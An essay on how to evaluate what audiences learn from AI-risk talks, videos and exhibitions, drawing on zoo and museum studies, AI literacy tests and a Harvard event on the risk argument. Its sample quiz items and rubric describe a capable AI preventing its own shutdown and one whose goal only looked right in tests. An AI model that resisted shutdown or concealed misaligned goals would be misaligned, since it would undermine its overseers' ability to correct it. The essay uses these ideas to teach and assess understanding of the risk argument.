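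In the study of 514 people, scores on the new test had a correlation of 0.58 with scores on another test of AI knowledge, so a faulty test does not explain why their correlation with self-ratings was only 0.04. Level of education had a correlation of 0.31 with scores on the new test, which made it a better predictor of how much someone in that sample knew about AI than their self-rating.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make self-ratings and test scores comparable by writing self-rating statements and multiple-choice questions about the same broad areas of AI literacy, such as understanding AI, using it and AI ethics. One statement was "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". One test question asked which classroom task would suit a chatbot at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its answers more varied. The highest of the 12 correlations between four kinds of self-rating and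 three kinds of test score was 0.24, which means that differences in self-ratings account for about 6 per cent of the differences in scores.

Short scales and quizzes are imprecise, which lowers any correlation between them, but correcting for this would raise the highest correlation only to about 0.3. Some of the statements also describe attitudes, so a teacher who agrees that "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology" may be telling the truth and still do badly on a test. Self-ratings might match test results more closely if people rated how well they understood one specific idea and then had to explain it, as they could after a talk about AI risk.

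These correlations show whether people who rate their knowledge higher know more than others, but not whether people overrate themselves on average or can tell that an event taught them something. Still, people who can't judge how much they know will probably struggle to judge how much they learned in an hour.

Self-ratings are also a poor guide to what people can do. In *GLAT* (2024), Jin and colleagues had 83 people take a test they had developed and rate their own ability with ChatGPT. According to Verí, the test predicted people's performance on tasks with an AI system better than their self-ratings did.

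### When confidence outruns knowledge

Learning a little about AI may raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge. Of the teachers in Taiwan, 186 had learned about AI literacy before and 102 had not. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical method to sort each set into groups with similar self-ratings and test scores. Among the teachers with earlier training, one group of 75 rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below on the test. No such group appeared among the teachers without training.

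This fits the idea, but the evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the teachers only once, so they can't show that training raised anyone's confidence, and confident teachers may be more likely to take courses. Another 73 of the trained teachers rated themselves highly and scored well, while 38 underrated themselves. Zhang and colleagues concluded that earlier training was associated with fewer extreme mismatches between self-ratings and scores.

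The risk may be greater for popular science than for teacher training. A course usually includes exercises that people can get wrong, while a well-made video can explain an argument without viewers ever having to repeat it. Each step feels obvious as the narrator explains it, and viewers may mistake that feeling for understanding. People at the Harvard talk also reported more confidence afterwards, which alone cannot show whether they understood more. An evaluator who asked only "How well do you understand this subject now?" could rate the smoothest video highest, even if a rougher one had taught more.

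### What people can report well

Self-reports are most useful for what an evaluator can't find out any other way. Only Ruth knows why she went to the talk and whether she wants to hear more. If she went because her husband had a spare ticket, her answers mean something different from those of someone who has followed the subject for years. Confidence can also be a goal in its own right, for example when a speaker wants people without technical training to feel able to join a debate about AI.

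People can also report their intentions, especially if the question doesn't suggest an answer. Falk and colleagues gave 86 zoo and aquarium visitors a prompt such as "Zoo – Conservation" and asked them to write down what came to mind. On leaving, the visitors changed or added to what they had written, and a researcher interviewed them about it. Forty-six per cent mentioned something they planned to do as a result of their visit. This is better evidence than a circled number because the visitors had to come up with the action themselves, but the word "conservation" gave them a strong hint, and their answers show only what they planned to do.

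Visitors can describe what they did reasonably well if they have something to jog their memory. Falk and colleagues couldn't follow people around in their study because the visits were too long and there were too many participants, so they lent visitors pedometers, and almost everyone came back to return them. The visitors then traced their route on a map and explained why they had gone to each place. An AI exhibition could do the same with a floor plan, though visitors would probably forget some displays they had only glanced at. People can also say where they think they picked up an idea, as Los Angeles residents did when researchers asked where they had learned a particular word.

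Visitors are also the best source on what they found memorable. An evaluator could ask 50 people leaving a talk, "What, if anything, will you tell someone else about this evening?" Suppose that 31 mention a funny clip of a robot falling over, 12 mention the speaker's prediction for 2030 and only four mention the argument about being switched off. The speaker would learn that the clip was distracting people from the main point. A rating of 6.2 out of 7 for "I learned a lot" would have hidden this. Like recorded conversations at an exhibit, open answers can also reveal misunderstandings.

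## Testing people before and after

An open question at the exit can reveal what people remember or misunderstand, but not whether they already thought so when they arrived. To find out, an evaluator can ask them the same questions on arrival and again as they leave. In a matched test, each person uses a code or a numbered sticker so the evaluator can compare their two sets of answers.

Matching each person's answers from before and after matters because some people leave before the second test. Suppose 100 people answer a question before a talk and 40 get it right. The talk teaches nobody anything, and 30 of the 60 who got the question wrong leave. The same 40 people get it right again afterwards, but only 70 people are now answering, so the share of correct answers rises from 40 to 57 per cent. An evaluator who compares only the 70 people who answered twice will see no change.

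Matching each person's answers from before and after also shows how many people learned the idea and how many became confused. If all 100 people stay and the number of correct answers rises from 40 to 55, 15 people may have learned the idea, or 25 may have learned it while 10 who had understood it became confused. In the second case, the speaker would want to know what confused them.

### Why scores can mislead

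Taking the first test can itself help people learn. Someone who has just had to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off will listen for the answer, and ordinary audiences don't get that prompt. An evaluator can check for this effect by having some people, chosen at random, skip the first test. If they do as well on the second test as everyone else, the first test probably made little difference.

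Research on zoos gives some reason to worry that testing people beforehand inflates the measured effect. *A meta‐analysis of the effect of visiting zoos and aquariums* (McNally, Webb and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 studies of visitors' knowledge, beliefs and behaviour. On average, visits improved these outcomes by 0.40 standard deviations, or 0.30 without four outlying studies. Studies that tested the same people twice found larger effects than those that compared different people. The first test may have caused this difference, but the two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways, such as what they taught and to whom.

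Because audiences select themselves, the results may not apply to people outside them. People who agree to fill in two forms may also be keener than the rest of the audience.

The last weakness is the lack of a comparison group. This matters more for a six-week course than for a one-hour talk, because people may learn about AI elsewhere during the course. But even at a talk, people taking the second test have seen the questions before, and if the questions ask for opinions, they can often guess how the speaker hopes their answers will change.

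### The Harvard talk

The best-documented before-and-after study of an AI risk event took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

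About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 filled in the first survey, 113 the second, and 89 both. The main question was how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent. Kestin and Soares calculated averages using the midpoint of each range.

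The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The second survey also included a question about how much people had heard about the subject before that day. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
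|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

One more person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, also moved up. Newcomers moved the most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them and people who had followed the subject for years had already made up their minds. Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, which is too few to support a conclusion about that group.

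Kestin and Soares calculate that 29 people moving up and six moving down is 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if each person who moved was equally likely to go either way. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. But the calculation doesn't distinguish people whom the argument persuaded from people who felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this social pressure and say that anonymous answers would reduce it but not remove it.

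The audience was also far from typical. Its average estimate before the talk was 50.5 per cent, whereas 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. In the audience, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so few people were left to persuade. After the talk, 96 per cent agreed, a difference of two or three people.

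Forty people answered only the first survey. If they were mostly sceptics who left early, the results from the 89 who answered both would make the talk look more effective than it was. Comparing the two groups' answers to the first survey would show whether they started with different views.

Soares wrote half of the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and Kestin moderated the event, so both had an interest in its success. They published their questions and method, reported that experts moved the other way and listed many of the study's weaknesses, so nothing suggests they hid anything. An outside evaluator would still have been more convincing, and might have chosen different questions.

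Those questions measured how people's beliefs shifted and how confident they were. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates of the risk also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares interpret this as people updating their beliefs with a greater sense of clarity. But the survey doesn't show whether any of the 29 people who raised their estimates could have explained why AI might be dangerous.

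### Three questions about understanding

The organisers could have found out by adding three questions to both surveys:

1. A company trains an AI system to run its warehouses, and the system passes every test. According to the book, why might a far more capable version still do serious harm?
   - (a) It might come to resent taking orders from people.
   - (b) It might have a goal that only looked right in the tests.
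   - (c) It might fall into the hands of a criminal group.
   - (d) It might contain an instruction that a programmer mistyped.
2. Today's chatbots learn from a vast amount of human writing. Why might that make them safer, and why might it not be enough?
3. A hospital uses an AI system to shorten waiting times and plans to switch it off for a week. Why might a far more capable system try to prevent this, even if it had no feelings?

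The answer to the first question is (b). For the second, listeners would get one mark for saying that such a system may have a better idea of what people want, and another for saying that it might know what they want without pursuing it. Kestin made the first point at the event. Kestin and Soares suggest that it may explain why two experts lowered their estimates, and written answers could have supported or undermined this. To answer the third question, listeners would have to realise that the system can't shorten waiting times while it is off.

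Someone who thinks Soares is completely wrong could get full marks on all three. The organisers recorded the event, so they could check that the audience had heard enough to answer. They could then report how many of the 29 people who moved up understood the argument better than before, and how many had become more worried without understanding it better.

### Wrong answers and lucky guesses

A multiple-choice question is quick to mark, but it works only if the wrong answers attract people who don't know the right one. The best wrong answers come from mistakes people actually make. In the warehouse question, (a) comes from films, (c) describes a real but different danger, and (d) reflects the common belief that engineers write an AI system's behaviour line by line. If the other options had been obviously absurd, nearly everyone would have chosen (b), even without knowing the answer.

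*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of a test question, from a course for the US Navy. An AI system learns to predict failures in aircraft landing gear, but engineers have described many past failures only as "mechanical issue" or "general maintenance". Trainees have to say how this affects the system. One wrong answer is that the system will become more accurate as it processes more data, which someone who knows a little about AI might well believe. The right answer is that it may struggle because the labels are inconsistent.

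Even with good wrong answers, some people will guess correctly. Suppose a question has four options and everyone who doesn't know the answer picks one at random. A quarter of them will get it right. If *k* is the share who know the answer and *p* is the share who get it right, then

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4, so *k* = (*p* − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

If 40 per cent of an audience get the question right before a talk, the share who know the answer is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 20 per cent. If 55 per cent get it right afterwards, the share who know is (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 40 per cent. The share who know the answer has therefore doubled, rising by 20 points, while the share of correct answers has risen by 15.

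Researchers who study physics teaching often use another measure, the normalised gain, which is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. Here the score rose by 15 points and could have risen by 60, so the gain is 15 ÷ 60, or 0.25. Correcting for guessing first multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so the gain is still 0.25 (20 ÷ 80), which means that a quarter of the people who didn't know the answer learned it from the talk.

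The normalised gain is useful for comparing audiences that start at different levels. If a second audience went from 80 to 85 per cent correct, its raw improvement would be only a third as large, but its gain would also be 0.25 (5 ÷ 20). The measure becomes erratic when people start near the top. An audience that slipped from 95 to 90 per cent would have a gain of −1, even though its score fell by only five percentage points.

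The correction for guessing works only if people guess at random, and they often don't. *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026) used a ten-question test with more than 1.8 million vocational students. On one question, only 8.2 per cent answered correctly. If that question had four options, the formula would imply that −22 per cent of the students knew the answer. A score that far below chance suggests that one wrong answer was very tempting, or that the question or its answer was faulty. The question also distinguished poorly between stronger and weaker students. The researchers kept it because its content was important and the sample was so large, but a large sample doesn't correct the flaws in a question.

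With enough people, researchers can estimate the chance of guessing each question correctly. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* did this for its 51-question AICOS test. People with almost no knowledge would have a 13 per cent chance of getting a question right on average, and the highest chance for any question was 35 per cent. Random guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. A small team can't make such estimates from 50 visitors, so it should publish the raw scores alongside any corrected ones.

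The questions also need to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. *Implicit Measures Help Demonstrate the Value of Conservation Education* describes a test of visitors before and after a tour of a bonobo sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Visitors improved significantly on two questions, but their total scores did not rise, largely because they already knew most of the answers. The AI risk audience at Harvard might well have shown no overall gain on an easy quiz either. Trying the questions on a few similar people beforehand would show which ones almost everyone can already answer.

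### Scoring answers in people's own words

Open questions don't let people pick the right answer from a list, but it is difficult to turn thousands of different answers into scores that other people can trust. *Evaluating the contribution of zoos and aquariums to Aichi Biodiversity Target 1* (Moss, Jensen and Gusset, 2015) provides a good model. The researchers surveyed 5,661 visitors to 26 zoos and aquariums in 19 countries, once on the way in and once on the way out.

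The researchers asked visitors to write down anything that came to mind when they thought of biodiversity, and to name up to two things they could do to help save animal species. They chose open questions partly so that the first survey would not give anything away. Staff were not to wear clothing with conservation messages or help people answer, and visitors didn't know they would get the same questions again when they left.

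The researchers read through the answers before deciding how to score them. They then wrote a rubric, a scoring guide that describes what an answer needs for each mark. This was their scale for the accuracy of answers about biodiversity:

| Score | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing accurate, or too vague to tell | "many things" |
| 2 | A mixture of accurate and inaccurate | None given |
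| 3 | Something biological, but no other detail | "species" |
| 4 | Accurate but vague, or only animals or only plants | "lots of life" |
| 5 | Nothing inaccurate, and both animals and plants | "all the animals and plants on our planet" |

Visitors could earn five more points for mentioning particular ideas, such as the connections between species or the importance of biodiversity to people. On the scale for actions, more specific answers scored higher. "Save ecosystems" scored low, "stop hunting" scored higher, and "I recycle my mobile phone for gorillas" got full marks because it described something the visitor personally did.

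One researcher scored all the answers. A second then scored a random sample of 294 without seeing the first researcher's scores. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for biodiversity and 0.84 for actions. Kappa is 1 when two coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

Kappa is more demanding than a simple percentage because it accounts for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 80 answers out of 100 as correct, and agree on 90 of the 100. If they had marked at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 68 (64 correct and four incorrect). They agreed on 22 more than that, out of a possible 32, so kappa is 22 ÷ 32, or 0.69. When McNally and colleagues checked their decisions about which zoo studies to include, two of them agreed on 87 per cent of a sample, for a kappa of 0.71.

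Moss and colleagues found modest gains in a sample of 5,661 visitors. The share who showed at least some understanding of biodiversity rose from 69.8 to 75.1 per cent, a difference of about 300 people. The share who could name something an individual could do to protect it rose from 50.5 to 58.8 per cent, or about 470 people. *Quantifying the Long-Term Impact of Zoo and Aquarium Visits*, by Jensen, Moss and Gusset, describes how the same team later contacted some of the visitors again.

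This is much stronger evidence than the earlier American study's "before visit" ratings, which visitors gave from memory. But an average of 46.2 per cent of the people approached refused to take part, and at one institution 76.5 per cent did. Those who refused looked similar in age, sex and ethnicity to those who agreed, but staff couldn't see how interested they were in conservation. The study also had no comparison group. The researchers acknowledge a small chance that the first survey made people more alert to information about biodiversity, and some may have looked out for the word on signs.

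Visitors who said they had seen or heard information about biodiversity improved more than those who hadn't. This fits the idea that the zoos taught them something, although attentive people are more likely both to notice a sign and to learn. Moss and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,340 visitors to seven British wildlife attractions, which found very little measurable effect from a single visit. Their own study was larger and could detect smaller changes, so the two results may be closer than they seem.

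The rubric was also generous. A visitor could count as showing some understanding by writing the single word "species", and could get the top accuracy score without explaining why biodiversity matters. The survey showed that more people could say roughly what biodiversity is. An AI project that wants people to understand an argument would need a stricter rubric, such as this one for the question about the hospital:

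| Score | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong, or no reason | "It's afraid of dying" |
| 1 | Close, but no link to the task | "It wants to keep running" |
| 2 | Correct reason | "It can't cut waiting times if it's off" |
| 3 | Correct reason, extended to another case | "It can't cut waiting times if it's off, and it might stop people changing its job for the same reason" |

Two people should score a few dozen answers with the rubric, discuss the ones they scored differently and rewrite any unclear standards. They should then score a fresh batch separately and calculate kappa. Shuffling together the answers from before and after the talk also helps, since a coder who knows that an answer came afterwards may score it more generously.

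### Personal meaning maps

For learning that doesn't fit a question with one right answer, evaluators can use a personal meaning map, a sheet of paper with a word or phrase in the middle. Before a visit, people write down whatever it brings to mind, and an interviewer asks them to explain what they wrote. After the visit, they get the same sheet back and change or add to it in a different colour. Falk and colleagues used a version of this with the prompt "Zoo – Conservation".

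For example, a visitor to an exhibition on AI risk might start her map with "robots", "losing jobs" and "*The Terminator*". On the way out, she crosses out the film, writes "nobody types in the goals" and draws a line from that to another new note, "tests might miss things". She has connected two ideas that a quiz might have tested separately. Maps are therefore good for detecting the "horizontal" learning that Sacco and colleagues described, in which people link things they already knew.

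Evaluators usually score a map on how many relevant words it contains, how many topics it covers, how much detail it gives and how well the person grasps the subject overall. The first two scores can rise just because someone feels more talkative at the end of a visit. The other two require judgement, so they need a rubric and a second coder. Each map also requires an interview, so the method suits a study of 30 visitors better than one of 3,000.

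### Ready-made tests of AI literacy

Few small teams have time to develop a good test, so a ready-made one is attractive. Since 2024, researchers have published several that measure what people know about AI instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge. Jin and colleagues' GLAT focuses on generative AI, which produces text or images. AICOS covers AI more broadly, and a shorter version, AICOS-S, followed in 2026. Verí describes a new test for adults by Klein-Avraham and colleagues.

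| Test | Questions | People tested | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLAT | 20 | 355 students in higher education | Understanding, using and evaluating generative AI, and ethics |
| AICOS | 51 | 514 German-speaking adults | Understanding, applying, creating and detecting AI, ethics, and generative AI |
| AICOS-S | 12 | 2,131 German-speaking adults | The same six as AICOS |
| Klein-Avraham and colleagues' test | 26 | 800 internet users in Israel | Technology, its users and society |
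| Zhang and colleagues' test | 25 | 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan | Understanding, using and evaluating AI, and ethics |

AICOS began as 282 questions from earlier tests and online courses. Its developers cut these to 107 by removing duplicates and badly written questions, then added some of their own to fill gaps. They tried the result on 514 people and kept the 51 questions that worked best or covered something no other question did. A typical person takes nearly 22 minutes to finish, longer than many of the videos the test might be used to evaluate. AICOS-S, which has 12 questions, is more practical and has published norms. The median German-speaking adult gets 8 right, so an evaluator can see whether an audience started out unusually knowledgeable.

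None of these tests appears to have a section on loss of control or any other catastrophic risk, so someone could get full marks without having heard the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AICOS includes safety in its definition of AI ethics, as one item alongside fairness, responsibility and transparency. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly regard understanding AI's limitations and risks as part of AI literacy, but that tests of how well people use AI rarely cover AI's place in society.

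*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, including staying switched on. Most were unfamiliar with it. The survey recorded what people said they knew, so it isn't a test of understanding, but the result matters for checking whether such a test works. The developers of AICOS checked their test partly by confirming that people with a background in computer science scored higher than others. That check might fail for a test on AI risk, because many computer scientists haven't studied the arguments. A better check would use people who have studied them, including some who reject them.

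General tests can also miss what a particular course taught. Bogart and colleagues gave Navy trainees a general AI literacy test before and after their course. The trainees improved on practical tasks, but their overall test scores did not rise. With only 13 trainees in each of the two groups, the researchers could easily have missed a small gain. Still, a video about why AI might resist being switched off would probably not help anyone answer questions about detecting AI or writing prompts.

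Questions written for one project suit it better but make its results hard to compare with those of other projects. *Toward a Systematic Evidence-Base for Science in Out-of-School Time* (Hussar, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008) recommended that funders encourage every American after-school science programme to include a few common questions, as a first step towards tests the whole field could share. AI educators could add their own questions to a shared set about risk, and use AICOS-S if they also wanted to measure their audience's general understanding of AI.

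### When the right answer changes

Questions about what AI can do may go out of date within months. One question in the test that Bogart and colleagues first used suggested that people could tell whether they were talking to an AI by making ironic remarks, because humans understood irony better. AI systems have since become good at irony, so someone who knew this could have a correct answer marked wrong. The researchers dropped 17 of the 30 questions because they were outdated, obscure or off topic.

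The same would happen to a question whose answer was that people are better than AI at proving theorems. The developers of AICOS warn that some of their questions may become obsolete and that the test will need regular revision. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (2026) explains that AI does some tasks well and fails at others that seem similar, and that the boundary between them moves with each new release.

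Changes in what AI systems can do are especially awkward for a before-and-after test that spans several months. Suppose a course starts in March, when no AI system can do a certain task, and ends in June, when a new one can. A student who answers "no" both times is right in March and wrong in June, and so seems to have forgotten something. If the evaluator keeps "no" as the correct answer, a student who has followed the news and answers "yes" in June loses the mark. The fairest solution is to drop the question from both tests.

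Other questions have no settled answer. Bogart and colleagues' revised test asked trainees to pick the false statement about generative AI, and the expected answer was "It has a deep understanding of the content it generates". Whether that is false depends on what "deep understanding" means, which AI researchers disagree about, so trainees had to guess which view the test's writers held.

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by putting a date in any question about what AI can do and checking the answer again just before each use. They should also rely more on questions about arguments, such as the hospital question. Its answer doesn't depend on what the latest system can do, so its rubric should stay valid for years.

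## Following people up months or years later

An exit test tests people while the subject is fresh. Some will forget the argument within a week. Others will come across it again in a newspaper or a conversation, connect it to what they heard, and understand it better than they did on the day. An evaluator has to reach the same people again months later to find out which happened.

In *Research in free choice learning*, Falk and Dierking (2009) described their long-term studies at the National Museum of Australia. Falk, who had led the 2007 zoo study, argued that people leaving a museum don't yet know what the visit was worth, and may not know for months or years. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for museums. If visitors have learned nothing by the time they leave, the museum can say that the learning will come later, and nobody can check this without a follow-up.

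Few institutions measure long-term effects. For *Investigating the Long-term Effects of Informal Science Learning at Zoos and Aquariums* (2015), Johnson, Thomas and colleagues reviewed 100 articles published over the previous decade and found only five studies that had collected data over more than six months. They also surveyed 117 senior staff at zoos and aquariums. Eight said their institution was trying to measure long-term effects, and most of the eight gave no details.

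### Recall and recognition

How much people seem to remember depends on how much help the question gives them. For the talk about the program that learned to play a video game by reaching a coin, a free recall question could be "What do you remember from the talk?", which gives no hint. A cued recall question supplies part of the memory: "The speaker described a program that had to reach a coin. What was the story meant to show?" A recognition question offers several explanations, and people choose the one they think is right.

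People usually find recognition easiest and free recall hardest. Someone who can't produce an idea unaided may still recognize it. Free recall therefore can't show whether an idea is "lost without trace or not brought to mind", a distinction taken from the title of a case study on forgotten college science quoted by Science-Education-Research, a website about science teaching.

Suppose an evaluator puts all three questions to 100 people as they leave the talk and again six months later, and everyone replies.

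| Question | Right on leaving | Right six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 35 | 10 |
| Cued recall | 55 | 35 |
| Recognition | 80 | 70 |

More than two thirds of those who knew the idea have forgotten it if measured by free recall, but only one in eight if measured by recognition, although some of the 70 who chose the right answer will have guessed. An evaluator who asked an open question at the exit and a multiple-choice one six months later would report that the number of right answers had doubled, from 35 to 70.

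The later test therefore has to use the same kind of question as the earlier one. If there is room for all three kinds, free recall should come first, because the other two reveal part of the answer. Which kind to rely on depends on what the project is meant to help people do. People need recall to explain an argument to a neighbour, but they may need only recognition to follow it when a politician brings it up.

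Pictures can also serve as cues. Researchers in Britain showed 129 primary school children photographs or videos of themselves using exhibits at a science centre. Both helped the children go back over the science behind the exhibits, and worked about equally well. The organisers of an AI exhibition could email visitors a picture of a display and ask what it was about, as long as they reported the results as cued recall.

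### Two years after a zoo visit

The best-known long follow-up of this kind is *Quantifying long-term impact of zoo and aquarium visits on biodiversity-related learning outcomes* (Jensen, Moss and Gusset, 2017). The researchers had already tested 5,661 visitors on biodiversity and how to protect it, and 1,640 of them had left an email address. In August 2015, at least two years after the visits, 161 of those who had left an address completed an online survey on the same two subjects, which the researchers scored on the same scales as before.

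Among the 161, understanding of biodiversity rose during the visit and then stayed level for two years. Knowledge of helpful actions rose during the visit and again afterwards. Jensen and colleagues call the result surprising and promising, and suggest that the later rise may be a "sleeper effect".

In research on persuasion, a sleeper effect occurs when a message becomes more convincing over time, typically because people remember the claim but forget that they distrusted its source. A viewer might dismiss a video attacking an AI company because a competitor paid for it, then a year later remember the accusation but not who funded it. Her belief would have changed without any gain in understanding. Jensen and colleagues instead think the visit may have made people pay more attention to conservation advice they came across elsewhere, so that they kept learning.

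That could be right, but the rise could have other causes. Some respondents had visited other zoos in the meantime, and repeat visitors in the original survey knew more. The United Nations was running its Decade on Biodiversity throughout those years, so people who had never visited a zoo may also have learned more about what they could do. The visitors had filled in the first two surveys on paper at the gate, probably with children waiting, and answered the third online, where they could take their time. A comparison group would have helped with the first two problems. Jensen and colleagues accept that their data are consistent with a lasting effect but do not prove one.

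### Who answers

Only 3 per cent of the original visitors, 161 people, took part in the follow-up. Jensen and colleagues argue that this is less worrying than it looks, because they compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones. Matching does solve one problem, since the average can't seem to rise just because weak scorers dropped out.

But matching determines only who is compared with whom, not who stays in the study. Suppose 1,000 people leave an exhibition with an average score of 5 out of 10. Two hundred of them are keen, keep reading about the subject and score 7 two years later. The other 800 forget some of it and drop to 4. The average for all 1,000 is now 4.6. If 80 of the keen people and only 20 of the others answer the follow-up, the average among those 100 is 6.4. An evaluator who compares each of them with their own earlier score therefore reports a rise of 1.4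 points, when the whole group has lost 0.4.

Something similar may have happened at the zoos. Jensen and colleagues report that the 161 respondents had scored higher than the full sample from the start. They concede that people more attuned to the subject, and so more likely to keep learning about it, may have been more likely to reply. Their earlier manuscript made the argument about matching without this concession, which undermines most of that argument.

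An evaluator can work out how much the missing people might matter. If a share *r* of the group replies and a share *p* of those who reply answer correctly, the lowest possible figure for the whole group assumes that everyone who stayed silent would have been wrong, and the highest assumes that they would all have been right:

lowest = *r* × *p*

highest = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

If 10 per cent of people reply and 60 per cent of them are right, the true share of correct answers lies between 6 and 96 per cent. The width of this range is always 1 − *r*, where *r* is the reply rate, so emailing ten times as many people would not narrow it if only a tenth of them replied. If 50 per cent replied and 60 per cent of those were right, the range would be 30 to 80 per cent.

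The truth is probably well inside the range, since the people who didn't reply would hardly have been all wrong or all right, but the evaluator can't tell where from the replies alone. Checking whether those who replied had done better than the rest on the earlier tests gives some guidance. That check can't rule out a problem, though, because the groups may diverge later. In the invented exhibition, the keen people left with the same average score as everyone else and pulled ahead only afterward.

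A better remedy is to try hard to reach a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Suppose 1,000 people attended, 100 replied and 60 of those were right. The evaluator picks 90 of the other 900 at random, telephones them, offers them money and gets answers from 72, of whom 27 are right. If the 18 who still don't answer are all wrong, 30 per cent of the 90 know the answer. If they are all right, 50 per cent do. Applying those figures to the 900 gives a range of 33 to 51 per cent for the whole audience, before allowing for sampling error. That range is 18 points wide, compared with 90 points without the follow-up.

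### Other follow-ups

The 2007 zoo study had a similar difficulty. Its researchers contacted visitors by telephone or email seven to eleven months after their visit. Marino and colleagues count 84 completed interviews from 592 participants, though the study's main text gives 83. Nobody reported how the participants who completed interviews differed from those who didn't.

Falk and colleagues found that 61 per cent of these visitors could talk about something they had learned. If the 592 are the whole group, the figure for all of them could be anywhere from 9 to 94 per cent. The interviewers asked open questions about the day and how people thought it had affected them, but did not repeat the ten multiple-choice questions, so the results can't show whether knowledge lasted. Scores on those questions had not risen overall by the exit, so there was no general gain to maintain. When asked what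 the zoo or aquarium had hoped visitors would take away, only 40 per cent mentioned conservation, the message the institutions most wanted to get across.

Canovan (2025), in *From curiosity to commitment*, surveyed adults a year after they had booked places at the Lancashire Science Festival in England. Of 1,030 people invited, 108 (10.5 per cent) sent usable replies. Many still remembered things they had learned, and many said the festival had prompted them to do something else related to science. These adults answered only once, so the survey did not measure what they knew before the festival. Canovan points out that festival audiences tend to be well off, highly educated and already interested in science.

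Researchers can find participants again more easily if they recruit them through a school. In *Quantifying the long-term impact of zoological education*, Collins, Corkery and colleagues (2020) tested 91 children aged 9 to 12 from one Irish school before a visit to Dingle Oceanworld Aquarium, straight after it and six months later. The children didn't know the third test was coming. All of them went to the aquarium, but only some had an extra lesson with hands-on activities. The table gives their average scores as percentages, combining knowledge, attitudes and how to behave around captive animals.

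| Group | Before | Just after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit and extra lesson | 77 | 83 | 82 |
| Visit only | 75 | 77 | 79 |

Collins and colleagues conclude that learning lasts beyond the visit. Six months later, the children who had the lesson had kept five of the six points they had gained, but the children without the lesson had gone on improving, so the first row alone understates how much the lesson's effect faded. The lesson group's gain from its starting point was about four points larger than the other group's on the day, and only about one point larger six months later. On the knowledge questions alone, 41 per cent of the children who had the lesson slipped back over those six months, while 41 per cent of the others improved.

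The groups were small, and both could have improved partly because they had seen the questions twice before. Children from the same school may also have talked to each other about what they had learned. Collins and colleagues suggest that the children who had the lesson were already scoring so high that they had less room to improve. Even so, the second row changes the interpretation of the first. Most follow-ups of talks and exhibitions have only a first row. Even this follow-up can't show what the visit itself achieved, because both groups went to the aquarium.

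Collins and colleagues also cite earlier follow-ups with mixed results. Two years after a course on the forest near their schools, children in Uganda still knew more about it than they had before the course. At one aquarium, visitors wrote a pledge to penguins, promising to be kinder to the environment, and more than a year later about half were still keeping it. At another aquarium, researchers who followed up with visitors after six to eight weeks found little lasting effect.

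How much visitors remember may depend on why they came. Falk and Storksdieck (2005) followed 200 randomly chosen visitors to the California Science Center in Los Angeles. In the 2009 talk, Falk compared two kinds of visitor to the centre's exhibition on human biology. "Explorers" came out of their own curiosity, while "facilitators" came for someone else's sake, often their children's. The two groups knew similar amounts when they arrived and when they left. Two years later, the explorers had kept what they had learned, but the facilitators had returned to roughly their starting level. Falk warned that part of the comparison might not be significant with so few people. If the pattern holds, an exit test at an AI exhibition would overestimate how much facilitators, such as parents, will remember. Asking visitors at the door why they came would show how many are facilitators.

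### What people remember

Interviewers can also ask people what they remember. *The long-term impact of interactive exhibits* reports interviews with 79 adults and children about six months after they had visited Launch Pad, a hands-on gallery at the Science Museum in London. Most of their memories were episodic (what had happened), and fewer were semantic (an idea or a fact). But more than a quarter of the memories of exhibits showed that people had since thought about the exhibits, often linking them to something they already knew or had seen on television.

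Episodic memories can last for many years. Everyone interviewed for *Museum recollections* could place a past visit in time and remember roughly how long it had lasted, and most could describe at least a few exhibits. The Museum of Science's *What Happens After They Leave* (2007) cites interviews in which 50 people recalled world's fairs they had attended nearly 20 years earlier. They often remembered the social aspects of their visits. A project that asked people whether they remembered its exhibition would therefore nearly always get an encouraging answer.

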